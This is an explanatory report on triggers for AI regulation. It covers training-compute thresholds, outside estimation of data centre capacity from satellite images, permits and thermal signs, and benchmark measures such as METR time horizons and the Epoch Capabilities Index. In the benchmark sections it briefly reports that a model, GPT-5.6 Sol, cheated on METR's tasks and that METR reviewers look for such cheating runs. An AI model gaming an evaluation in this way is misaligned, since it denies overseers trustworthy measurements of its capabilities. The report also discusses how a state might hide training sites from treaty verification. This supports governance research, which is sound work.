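The third problem is that a model can become more capable after training without any increase in its training compute. Its developer can give it tools, such as web search or a place to run code, or let it work on a problem for longer. If Llama 3.1 405B generated 100,000 tokens while working on a single problem, at two operations per parameter per token, it would use about 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. A thousand such attempts would use about two millionths of the compute used to train it. Adding compute at the time of use to the training total would therefore barely change the total, so lawmakers who wanted to count it would need a separate measure.

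Better training methods also make a fixed threshold less reliable, because they let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. If efficiency tripled every year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ in about two years. Epoch AI thinks lawmakers could handle this by updating the threshold, if it were the only change. But they would first have to decide what the threshold is for. A threshold meant to catch models that could help a novice make a weapon would have to fall as methods improve, while one meant to cover only the most advanced models would have to rise as developers spend more.

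California's definition covers models at the frontier, and the state told its reviewers to keep it that way. Legislators acknowledged that less advanced models may one day pose catastrophic risks, which may require another law. The European definition also tracks the most advanced models, although the Commission can designate others.

Caputo feared a more drastic change in January 2025, when several leading companies had reportedly been disappointed by their latest pretraining runs. He argued that if pretraining reached a ceiling, many more companies would catch up with the leaders and then compete by other means, overwhelming regulators used to watching a few big firms. Pretraining has continued to produce better models, so it has not reached that ceiling.

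Caputo's narrower point about the European law still holds. Regulators with limited staff need a cutoff to decide where to look, so in practice the 10²⁵ line is likely to matter more than the word "presumption" suggests. The Commission's power to designate a smaller model helps only if someone notices that model. One of his alternatives is a trigger based on training data, such as stricter rules for models specialised for biological research. That could cover a small model that is dangerous because of what it has learned, though outsiders would find it even harder to check what data a company used.

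### How outsiders estimate compute

If the developer publishes the number of parameters and training tokens, as Meta did, anyone can do the calculation. Anyone can download an open-weight model and count its parameters, but they can't tell from the weights how many tokens the developer trained it on. For a closed model, an outsider usually has to guess both numbers, or use the hardware formula and guess the number of chips, the length of the training run and how efficiently the chips worked.

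The errors in those guesses multiply. Suppose that news reports and company statements suggest that a training run used 20,000 to 30,000 H100s for 60 to 90 days, and that the chips achieved 30% to 50% of their peak speed. The lowest combination gives 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the highest gives 1.2 × 10²⁶. An outsider could be confident that the model is above the European threshold but could not say whether it is above the American one. The range would be wider if the outsider did not know the numerical precision, because an H100 performs about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and the Commission counts operations at either precision equally.

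Outside estimates may also count compute differently from the law. Epoch AI adds up pretraining and later training but leaves out the compute used to produce synthetic data. If it estimated a model at 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the developer had used another quarter of that to produce non-public synthetic data, the total under the European rules would be about 1.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch's estimate would then put the model below the 10²⁵ threshold when it was legally above it, even if the estimate was exactly right by Epoch's own definition.

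Epoch AI calls its figures for OpenAI's o3 speculative, and says there is no public information on how much compute o1 needed compared with GPT-4o. When better evidence is missing, a researcher can estimate a model's training compute by comparing its test scores with those of models whose compute is known. This is a poor way to check a legal threshold, though it may be good enough for tracking the industry. It would overestimate the compute of a model trained by an unusually efficient method, and the estimate would depend on the very capability that compute is supposed to indicate.

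An estimate that is off by a factor of three would still correctly place a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP above every current legal threshold, but it could put a model near a threshold on the wrong side. Settling such a case requires access to the developer's records. The European Commission can demand information from a developer and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but journalists and rival companies have no such power. The public can therefore check compute only roughly, unless the developer publishes its figures and others have some reason to believe them.

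### Compute as a first filter

Epoch AI still suggests using compute thresholds to pick out the models that deserve scrutiny, and tests to find out what those models can do. Developers allocate compute before training, auditors can check it afterwards, and the figures can be compared between companies. The most advanced capabilities will probably continue to appear first in the models that use the most compute.

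An imperfect indicator is much better suited to triggering testing and paperwork than to triggering a halt. A false alarm would take up some of a developer's staff time in the first case, but could block a company's next product in the second. A rule that stopped all training at 10²⁵ FLOP would have blocked Llama 3.1 405B, which is far weaker than the models that companies now sell. People who want limits immediately could reply that a compute cap works before anyone has demonstrated a danger, and that this benefit justifies some needless restriction. Their argument justifies a cap as a precaution, but it does not show that training compute measures danger.

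When a compute threshold serves as a filter, missing a dangerous model is a more serious error than catching a harmless one, because a model below the threshold may never be tested. This favours a low threshold, with a quick exemption for harmless models and a way to cover dangerous models that fall below it. The European law has all of these features, at least on paper. The state laws set a threshold ten times higher and include no power to designate a smaller model. California's reviewers can only recommend a new definition, which the legislature then has to pass.

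The state laws do have a second stage. Compute determines which large developers must look for dangerous capabilities, and what they do next depends on the capability thresholds in their safety frameworks. Each developer chooses its own test and sets its own threshold, so outsiders find this stage much harder to check than a compute figure.

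## What can be seen of large training sites from outside

To estimate a developer's training compute, outsiders have to guess how many chips it used, based partly on the buildings that hold them. A large AI data centre usually takes more than a year to build, and the biggest draw as much electricity as a mid-sized city. Analysts describe a site's computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match its speed.

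### Buildings and cooling equipment

Construction is often the earliest sign, and anyone can watch it in free pictures from the European Sentinel-2 satellites, whose ten-metre pixels are enough to show cleared land and new buildings. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares pictures of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with announcements by its builder, Khazna. Fenced construction yards were visible in May 2024, five months before Khazna announced the project. In April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete, but a picture taken less than three weeks earlier showed unfinished foundations. The steel was nearly complete only in August, though Khazna may have meant something else by its statement.

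Epoch AI found that large sites take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). This gives outsiders long notice before a site starts operating. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* describes a site still under construction that Epoch expects to hold about 5.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2028, more than four times as many as today's largest site.

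From above, a data centre can look like a warehouse, but analysts can usually identify it by its cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and the substation that connects it to the electricity grid. To count the fans on a cooling unit, they need images with a resolution of about 30 centimetres per pixel. Recent images that sharp cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars each.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how to estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity chips use becomes heat, so the equipment must be able to remove about as much heat as the computers draw in power. Epoch identifies the type of cooling unit, counts the units and fans, and estimates each unit's capacity from the specifications of hundreds of products. At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, it counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and estimated that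 they could remove 210.5 megawatts (MW) of heat. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which is equivalent to about 212 MW using the industry's usual conversion.

Estimating a site's power from its cooling equipment goes wrong when the analyst misidentifies the equipment. Epoch once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of that size, because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard building has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of chips.

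### Power connections and permits

Diesel backup generators pollute the air, so American data centres normally need an air quality permit, which lists the number of generators and their capacity. The application may also include blueprints and the number of buildings planned. Where local governments put these documents online, anyone can read them, sometimes before there is a building to photograph. But plans change, disclosure rules vary by place, and non-disclosure agreements hide details of many projects. The industry defends these agreements as a way to keep plans from competitors, according to NBC News' *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (2025).

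Residents of Memphis, Tennessee, were able to hold xAI to a permit limit because it applied to something outsiders could count, the gas turbines at the company's Colossus site. xAI had permission for 15 temporary turbines, but aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra ones. A satellite image showed 12 turbines in October, and by then the company had permission for 15 permanent ones.

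Utilities and governments can see more than the public, because they have records of how much electricity each customer uses. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would treat unusually high consumption as a reason for an inspection. It notes that states can share electricity data more readily than most intelligence. Grid records will miss some sites, however, because more data centres are generating their own power. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 GW of planned gas generation dedicated to data centres, but those turbines are easy to see and need their own air permits.

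### Heat, chips and company filings

Heat is the last sign to appear, and it shows that a site is running. SynMax, a company that sells this kind of monitoring, flew a thermal camera over a new data centre and found the cooling units uniformly cold, which meant the equipment was in place but not in use (*From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures*). HotSat-2, a satellite launched in March 2026, takes thermal pictures with 3.5-metre pixels, which may make such checks possible without a drone. Ordinary pictures sometimes show that a site is running too. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes water vapour above a cooling tower and coloured "ghosts" around turning fans at Huawei's campus in Horinger, in northern China.

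None of these pictures shows which chips are inside. Companies sometimes disclose this. Crusoe, which built a site in Abilene, Texas, for OpenAI, gave the number of chips there in its 2024 impact report. Otherwise, analysts look at which chips the owner bought shortly before the building opened. Cottier and Bye estimated from the cooling units that four buildings at Horinger could power 286 MW of computing equipment. They assumed that Huawei installed chips about four months after the chips were sold, and concluded that the three buildings already running held about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

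### Epoch AI's dataset

Epoch AI combines all these signs in a public dataset of large AI data centres. It finds candidate sites through news reports, company announcements, social media and other databases, and sometimes by chance while looking for another site. It then checks them against satellite pictures, permits and company documents. Most sites in the dataset are in the United States, and nearly all began operating in 2024 or later or are still under construction.

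Epoch AI's latest totals list 96 sites with 15.1 GW of capacity for computing equipment, or 19.6 GW including cooling and other overheads. For comparison, New York City's peak demand is 11 GW. On 3 December 2026, Epoch estimated that the dataset covered 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity (90% confidence interval: 30% to 79%), up from about 15% in November 2025 (404 Media, *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*) and about 27% in July 2026 (Liang 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). More than half of the world's capacity may be at sites the dataset does not include, many of them smaller than 100 MW.

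Epoch expects its estimates of a site's electrical capacity for computing equipment to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. Its cooling model gave figures between 77% and 118% of other estimates for the same sites, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because Epoch had used some of those estimates to tune the model. Several independent sources are more convincing, and Epoch had six for Abilene. They put each building at between 139 and 190 MW, and Epoch settled on 147 MW. Its estimates of how many H100-equivalents a site holds are less certain because it usually has to infer the type of chip as well, as at Horinger.

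### From power to training compute

An outsider can divide a site's power by the power each chip needs, then apply the European Commission's hardware method to the resulting number of chips:

training compute = (site power ÷ power per chip) × speed per chip × utilisation × time

Suppose a site has 1 GW for computing equipment and each H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts (kW). The chip uses 0.7 kW, and the rest of the server and the network use the other half. The site then holds about 700,000 chips. If each can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40% of that speed for 90 days, the total is about 2.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

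Newer chips do more computing with the same power. Epoch lists Colossus 2, the largest site by computing capacity, at 946 MW and 1.112 million H100-equivalents, or 0.85 kW per H100-equivalent. Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, uses more power but has only 818,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.27 kW each. If the four buildings at Horinger have similar capacities, Huawei's chips need about 2.6 kW per H100-equivalent. A gigawatt could therefore support about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2 but only about 380,000 at Horinger.

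The table changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row.

| Assumption | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Original example | 2.2 × 10²⁷ |
| 0.85 kW per H100-equivalent, as at Colossus 2 | 3.7 × 10²⁷ |
| 2.6 kW, as at Horinger | 1.2 × 10²⁷ |
| The 1 GW includes cooling and other overheads | 1.7 × 10²⁷ |
| 8-bit numbers, which double the speed | 4.4 × 10²⁷ |
| Utilisation of 30% | 1.7 × 10²⁷ |
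| Utilisation of 50% | 2.8 × 10²⁷ |
| A run of 30 days | 0.7 × 10²⁷ |
| A run of 180 days | 4.4 × 10²⁷ |
| Half the site serves customers | 1.1 × 10²⁷ |
| Colossus 2's chips and 8-bit numbers | 7.3 × 10²⁷ |

Epoch believes most frontier training runs use 8-bit numbers, so the last row is probably the best guess for a new American site devoted entirely to one 90-day run.

Even an outsider who knew that the site had 1 GW of Colossus 2's chips could not closely estimate the compute used in a training run. A 30-day run on half the site, with 16-bit numbers and 30% utilisation, would take about 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A 180-day run on the whole site, with 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation, would take about 1.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, forty times as much. Both totals are above every legal compute threshold in force. In the original example, the site would pass the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in about four days.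 An outsider can therefore be confident that the owner could cross the threshold, but can't tell whether it has.

Power can also be a poor guide to growth in computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that the site's capacity will more than quadruple by the third quarter of 2028, from 199,000 to 904,000 H100-equivalents, while its power for computing rises by only two thirds, from 237 to 395 MW.

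### What the chips are doing

Developers can use the same chips to train models, run experiments or answer customers' questions, and the building looks the same from outside in each case. Outsiders may not know which company uses a site, because developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing from others and often keep the details secret. Epoch's entry for Google Omaha lists Google DeepMind as the user but marks this as speculative.

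A developer can also spread a training run over several sites. Epoch generally counts buildings less than 10 kilometres apart as one data centre, whether or not they are networked. If a developer linked five sites of 200 MW each, it could do the run in the example without owning a gigawatt site. Adding up all of a company's sites would give an upper limit on its capacity, but only if outsiders knew which sites it used.

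Confirming what the chips are doing requires access inside the site. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes a scheme in which states install verification hardware in data centres and set up another data centre, which both sides have verified, to run confidential checks. It estimates that this could be possible within a few years if states make a serious effort.

### How large a hidden site could be

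Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, looked for the size below which a data centre is no longer recognisable. The table gives their findings and the compute each site could supply in 90 days at 10¹⁵ operations a second and 40% utilisation.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Compute in 90 days (FLOP) | View from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 100 MW | 3 × 10²⁶ | Difficult to conceal |
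| 10,000 | about 10 MW | 3 × 10²⁵ | Cooling equipment unusually large for the building |
| 1,000 | about 1 MW | 3 × 10²⁴ | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 | about 0.1 MW | 3 × 10²³ | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

One paper concludes that satellites can reliably detect sites above about 10 MW if nobody is hiding them. It relies on one test of an image classifier, which recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below. An analyst at the Federation of American Scientists thinks it may be impossible to find even a very large data centre from pictures alone without already knowing where it is. These views may be compatible, because recognising a data centre in a picture is easier than searching a whole country for one. If a classifier wrongly flagged one in a thousand ordinary buildings, a search of a million buildings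 would produce about a thousand false alarms. Electricity records can also produce false alarms, because cryptocurrency mines, like data centres, draw large amounts of power day and night.

Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a state is deliberately hiding a site with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents. A training run on 10,000 could reach the European compute threshold in about a month and the American one in about ten months. A run on 100,000 could reach the American threshold in a month.

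Chip sales give a looser limit. As of 2025, Epoch had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them, and Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders could trace all but roughly a million of the rest. They treat that million as an upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The number of untraced chips may have grown since then.

A hidden site also needs power, but a state might supply it without using the grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s use about 130 MW and notes that some aircraft carriers' reactors can generate that much.

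*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed, and concludes that a mine or an ordinary industrial building would be easier to use. Currents would usually disperse the heat before a satellite could detect it, and listening devices would have to be within roughly 5 to 20 kilometres to detect the site. But only about 60 ships can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay the power cables such a site needs, so the construction would be fairly easy to notice. Repairs would be a greater problem. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 chips, the run was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days.

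A developer might instead divide a secret run among many small sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that, with a pause already in force, investigators would very probably discover such an operation. MIRI is a research institute that has proposed an international agreement to control AI computing. Koopmanschap and Barten are less optimistic because they expect better training methods to let developers reach dangerous capabilities with less computing. As that happens, they expect finding hidden capacity to become impracticable sooner than tracking new chips or monitoring declared sites.

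### Rules that could rest on these signs

The most natural use of this evidence is to support a duty to register large sites. President Biden's revoked order set a data centre threshold of 10²⁰ operations a second, which is about 100,000 H100-equivalents at 16-bit precision. A site of that size would need 140 MW with H100s or 85 MW with chips like those at Colossus 2. If a law required owners to register such a site when construction began, outsiders could compare the register with satellite pictures a year or more before the site opened. Some cases would still be unclear, such as Horinger, where the estimate ranges from below the threshold to above it.

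An unregistered site or unexplained power use could also trigger an inspection. Inspectors would sometimes find only a cryptocurrency mine, but they could determine things that outsiders cannot, such as which chips are inside and what those chips are running.

People who want limits now could use the same signs to enforce a cap on new data centres. If the cap were stated in megawatts, drafters would have to lower it regularly, because computing performance per watt is growing about 1.6-fold a year. Under a fixed cap, the permitted computing capacity would rise to about 2.6 times its starting level in two years.

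These signs cannot show that a model is dangerous, and they are too imprecise to show how much compute a particular model took to train. A rule that required a pause whenever a gigawatt site opened would stop a company that wanted the site only to serve customers. It would also miss a developer using a much smaller site to train a specialised biology model that could help a novice make a weapon.

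## Benchmark scores and task length as capability triggers

Someone has to test a model to learn whether it could help that novice. Two published measures each reduce a model's abilities to a single number, which makes them tempting as triggers. METR's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a score that Epoch AI fits statistically to a model's results on many benchmarks.

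### How METR measures a time horizon

According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them as they work through each task as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates. The tasks range from questions that take a few seconds to projects that take about 30 hours.

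A model then attempts each task six times, with tools that let it run code. Software scores the attempts, and reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the success rate against the logarithm of task length. One way to write the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the length of the task, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% horizon. When t equals h, the formula gives 50%.

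METR (2026) estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. The logistic curve through those two points predicts that the model would complete about 72% of one-hour tasks and 22% of 40-hour tasks, although METR had no 40-hour tasks to test the second prediction. A model can therefore sometimes complete tasks far longer than its horizon, which matters if a single success could do harm.

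A horizon of five hours refers to tasks that take people five hours, and models usually finish them much faster. A model with this horizon can't necessarily replace five hours of an employee's work, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear answers, and the people METR times are new to them, as a freelancer would be.

### How Epoch AI combines benchmarks

A single benchmark distinguishes models only for a short time, because weak models all score near zero and strong ones all score near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined many benchmarks of different difficulty into one scale, using the formula

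score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates models. σ is a sigmoid, another S-shaped curve. If α is 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Models one, two and three units more capable score 73%, 88% and 95%, respectively.

A computer estimates C, D and α by searching for the values that best reproduce all the known scores, much as chess ratings are calculated from the results of games. Two models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, provided that other models' scores link the benchmarks. The first version used 1,324 scores, and Epoch AI now rates 264 models using 59 benchmarks. The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. On the public scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5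 scores 150.

Ho and colleagues acknowledged that one number can't fully describe a model. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse. The choice of benchmarks can therefore determine which company a trigger affects. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an overall ECI of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 an overall ECI of 164. On software benchmarks alone, Astra scores 164 and Fable 167. A threshold of 165 would apply only to Astra on the overall index and only to Fable on the software index.

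### Current values and the speed of progress

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy Lee, 2026) gives the horizons of the first three models below. The horizon for GPT-6 Astra comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report by The Information on METR's November update.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
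| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 126 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 142 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week | 166 |

Both measures have risen faster in recent years. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and suggested that the pace may have quickened in 2024. Faisal puts the latest doubling time at about 3.6 months. Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in the best ECI score to April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in time horizons to October 2024, around the time companies began training models to reason at length. But the two findings are not independent, because METR's time horizons are one of the 59 benchmarks in the ECI.

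Progress may have accelerated again since then. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR studied Anthropic's progress and estimated that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

### Why a correct ranking doesn't measure danger

The four models in the table rank in the same order on both measures, and few people would dispute that order. But the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra is 16 points on one scale and a thirteenfold increase on the other, and neither figure measures how much more dangerous Astra is.

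Equal proportional increases in an AI's time horizon may not be equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Tasks that take humans 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

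The danger from a model can also rise unevenly with its benchmark score. Suppose that making a weapon takes ten steps, that a novice relies on a model for each, and that one wrong answer ruins the attempt. If the model is right 50% of the time, the novice's chance of success is about 0.1%. That chance rises to 0.6% at 60%, 2.8% at 70%, 10.7% at 80%, and 35% at 90%, so the model would pass Karnofsky's suggested 10% tripwire between 70% and 80%. A test could rank every model correctly without showing where the tripwire lies. To find it, researchers would have to run something like the trial with novices on at least one model.

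High scores can also overstate what a model does in practice. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with internal data from OpenAI and Google, all at 80% success. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Company research is messier than METR's tasks, so the comparison doesn't show that METR mismeasured its own tasks. But it suggests that a rule meant to take effect when AI can do research unaided would take effect too early if drafters assumed the benchmark horizon applied to such research.

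General benchmark scores, like training compute, are therefore better suited to triggering more specific tests than a halt. Unlike compute, scores also reflect gains from better training methods and tools.

### A threshold inside the error range

In early 2026, METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 66 hours. Suppose a rule required stronger safeguards at 40 hours. The best estimate would be well below the threshold, but the data would not rule out a horizon above it.

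A rule can specify which figure counts. The last column below assumes that horizons double every four months and that the interval keeps the same proportional width.

| Figure that must reach 40 hours | Value for Opus 4.6 | Met in February 2026? | When a later model would meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 5.3 hours | No | After about a year |
| Central estimate | 12 hours | No | After about seven months |
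| Upper bound | 66 hours | Yes | Already met |

If the interval accounts for every source of error, a rule based on the lower bound gives a false alarm at most about once in 40 measurements of models below the threshold, but it can fire very late. A rule based on the upper bound misses at most about one in 40 models above the threshold, but it can fire long before there is any danger. A rule based on the central estimate has about an even chance of firing when a model is exactly at the threshold.

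The choice of bound also affects a developer's incentive to improve the test. A developer benefits from an imprecise test under a lower-bound rule, because a wide interval keeps the lower bound down. An upper-bound rule gives it a reason to pay for more long tasks, since a narrower interval might show that its model is below the threshold. This is a good argument for using the upper bound when the required response places little burden on the developer.

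The 66 hours are harder to defend when the response is drastic. If the interval is treated as a rough probability distribution, bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale above 12 hours, the chance that Opus 4.6's horizon was above 40 hours was about 8%. Acting on an 8% chance makes sense if a missed crossing would do at least 11 times as much harm as a false alarm. A few weeks of extra testing would easily be justified on that basis if the danger were a biological weapon. A halt to all training might not be, and people would disagree about how much harm a missed crossing or a false alarm would do.

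METR (2026) attributes much of the width of its published interval to the choice of tasks, which can often move a horizon by a factor of two in either direction. The interval also leaves out some errors. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that including uncertainty in the human task times, which METR treats as exact, widened the intervals by 14%. If the people METR timed were systematically faster or slower than typical experts, by as much as individuals differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

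A law could avoid some of these disputes by defining the horizon as whatever METR's procedure produces, but it would have to specify which version of the procedure. When METR (2026) introduced a new set of tasks in January, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and GPT-5's rose by 55%. GPT-5's horizon had been about 2 hours 17 minutes, so the revision would have moved it past a three-hour threshold even though the model had not changed. The ECI has a similar problem, because Epoch recalculates every score when it adds a benchmark.

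Anthropic already has a trigger whose threshold lies inside the error range of METR's estimate. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold, which is in Anthropic's July 2026 policy. It is met when Anthropic observes or expects capabilities advancing at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and automated research is a plausible cause. METR's central estimate of the recent acceleration is also about twofold. Anthropic would be about at the threshold if the rule used the central estimate, below it if the rule used the lower bound, and well above it if the rule used the upper bound. Cotra, who works at METR but did not contribute to its study, thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" it.

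Ho and colleagues hoped the ECI could give early warning of this kind of change. In simulations, they reliably detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. But they simulated a single sudden acceleration, and a gradual one would be harder to date.

### When models outgrow the test

A benchmark saturates when models get so close to the highest possible score that it can no longer distinguish between them. The best score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 43.9% in 2020 to 86.4% in 2023. Since 2024, leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%, and about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, as Timothy Lee notes. A trigger set at 95% on MMLU might never fire, however capable models become.

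METR's test has no maximum score, so it saturates differently. Once a model solves most of the longest tasks, it fails too few to show where its limit lies, and the confidence interval around its estimated time horizon widens. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) counted 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once. Joel Becker of METR told Timothy Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the model's horizon to eight hours or to 20 hours.

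METR's estimates became less reliable with later models. In March 2026 it tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and put its horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder. Only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long, and METR now labels any figure above 16 hours unreliable. In June it could not give a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated (Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*). By then, a rule with a 40-hour threshold would have relied on a test with no 40-hour tasks.

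METR has since added much longer tasks. It published the results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. It is again unclear whether the 40-hour trigger has been met, this time because the central estimate for GPT-6 Astra, about a working week, is so close to it.

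Longer tasks are expensive to make. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers can take a month off to do it. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they would grow from 40 hours to 160 in about seven months, which may be less time than it takes to build and check the tasks.

Forecasts are an uncertain guide for setting a lasting threshold. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest task horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and she gave a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached half her median within weeks, and by March she thought her software forecasts had been much too conservative. GPT-6 Astra's result is near the top of her forecast range.

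Drafters who want a trigger that is two or three years away may pick a score simply because current models are far below it. In January 2026, when the best score on FrontierMath was about 25%, they might have chosen 50%. Models could then reach that score much sooner than the drafters expected. If 50% marked the start of a danger, the alarm would still be correct, though the safeguards might not be ready. But if the drafters had chosen 50% only because it seemed distant, reaching it would be little evidence of danger.

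Errors in a test can cause the opposite mistake, in which a capable model fails to set off the trigger. In the main part of the original FrontierMath, 43% of the problems had errors, according to Epoch AI, which has since introduced a second version. A model that solved every sound problem on that original version would still have fallen short of a 75% threshold. A threshold set years ahead therefore needs a rule for what happens when the test stops working. The drafters could treat a model as over the threshold whenever the test can no longer show that it is below. This default would encourage developers to support new tests, but it would also penalize them when test writers are slow.

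The ECI may stay useful longer than any one benchmark, since Epoch can add harder tests as old ones saturate. But the scale is least certain for its newest benchmarks. Few models have done well on them yet, and Ho and colleagues think this makes the benchmarks look harder than they are.

### A model's best and its consistent performance

A model that scores well on single attempts can still be unreliable over repeated ones. If a model has a 95% chance of answering correctly each time, and its mistakes are independent, it will get three answers in a row right about 86% of the time and ten in a row about 60% of the time. A trigger could be based on either the best a model can do or what it does consistently.

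The ECI measures something close to a model's best performance, because Epoch takes the model's highest score on each benchmark across different settings, such as how long the model may think. METR publishes both 50% and 80% horizons, and Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was nearly eleven times as long as its 80% horizon. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks to measure one.

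For misuse, a trigger should usually be based on a model's best performance, because an attacker who can recognise a working result can keep trying. If a model succeeds in 20% of independent attempts at breaking into a computer, ten attempts give an 89% chance of at least one success. Real attempts, however, are not fully independent. On tasks of around two hours, close to its time horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, which were the only tasks where retrying would have helped.

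Consistency matters more when the user can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. The novice in the ten-step example can't, so an unreliable model might not help them. Consistent performance is also the better measure for deciding whether to lift a restriction, such as one on letting a model run a power grid without supervision, because a developer that wants to show its model is safe to trust should have to show how it performs at its worst.

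### What outsiders can rerun

Once a company sells access to a model, anyone with the money can run a public benchmark on it. Ho and colleagues published their code, and fitting the index takes a few seconds. METR publishes its analysis code and the results of its runs, and Fithian and ErnestScribbler used them to recalculate the horizons without METR's help.

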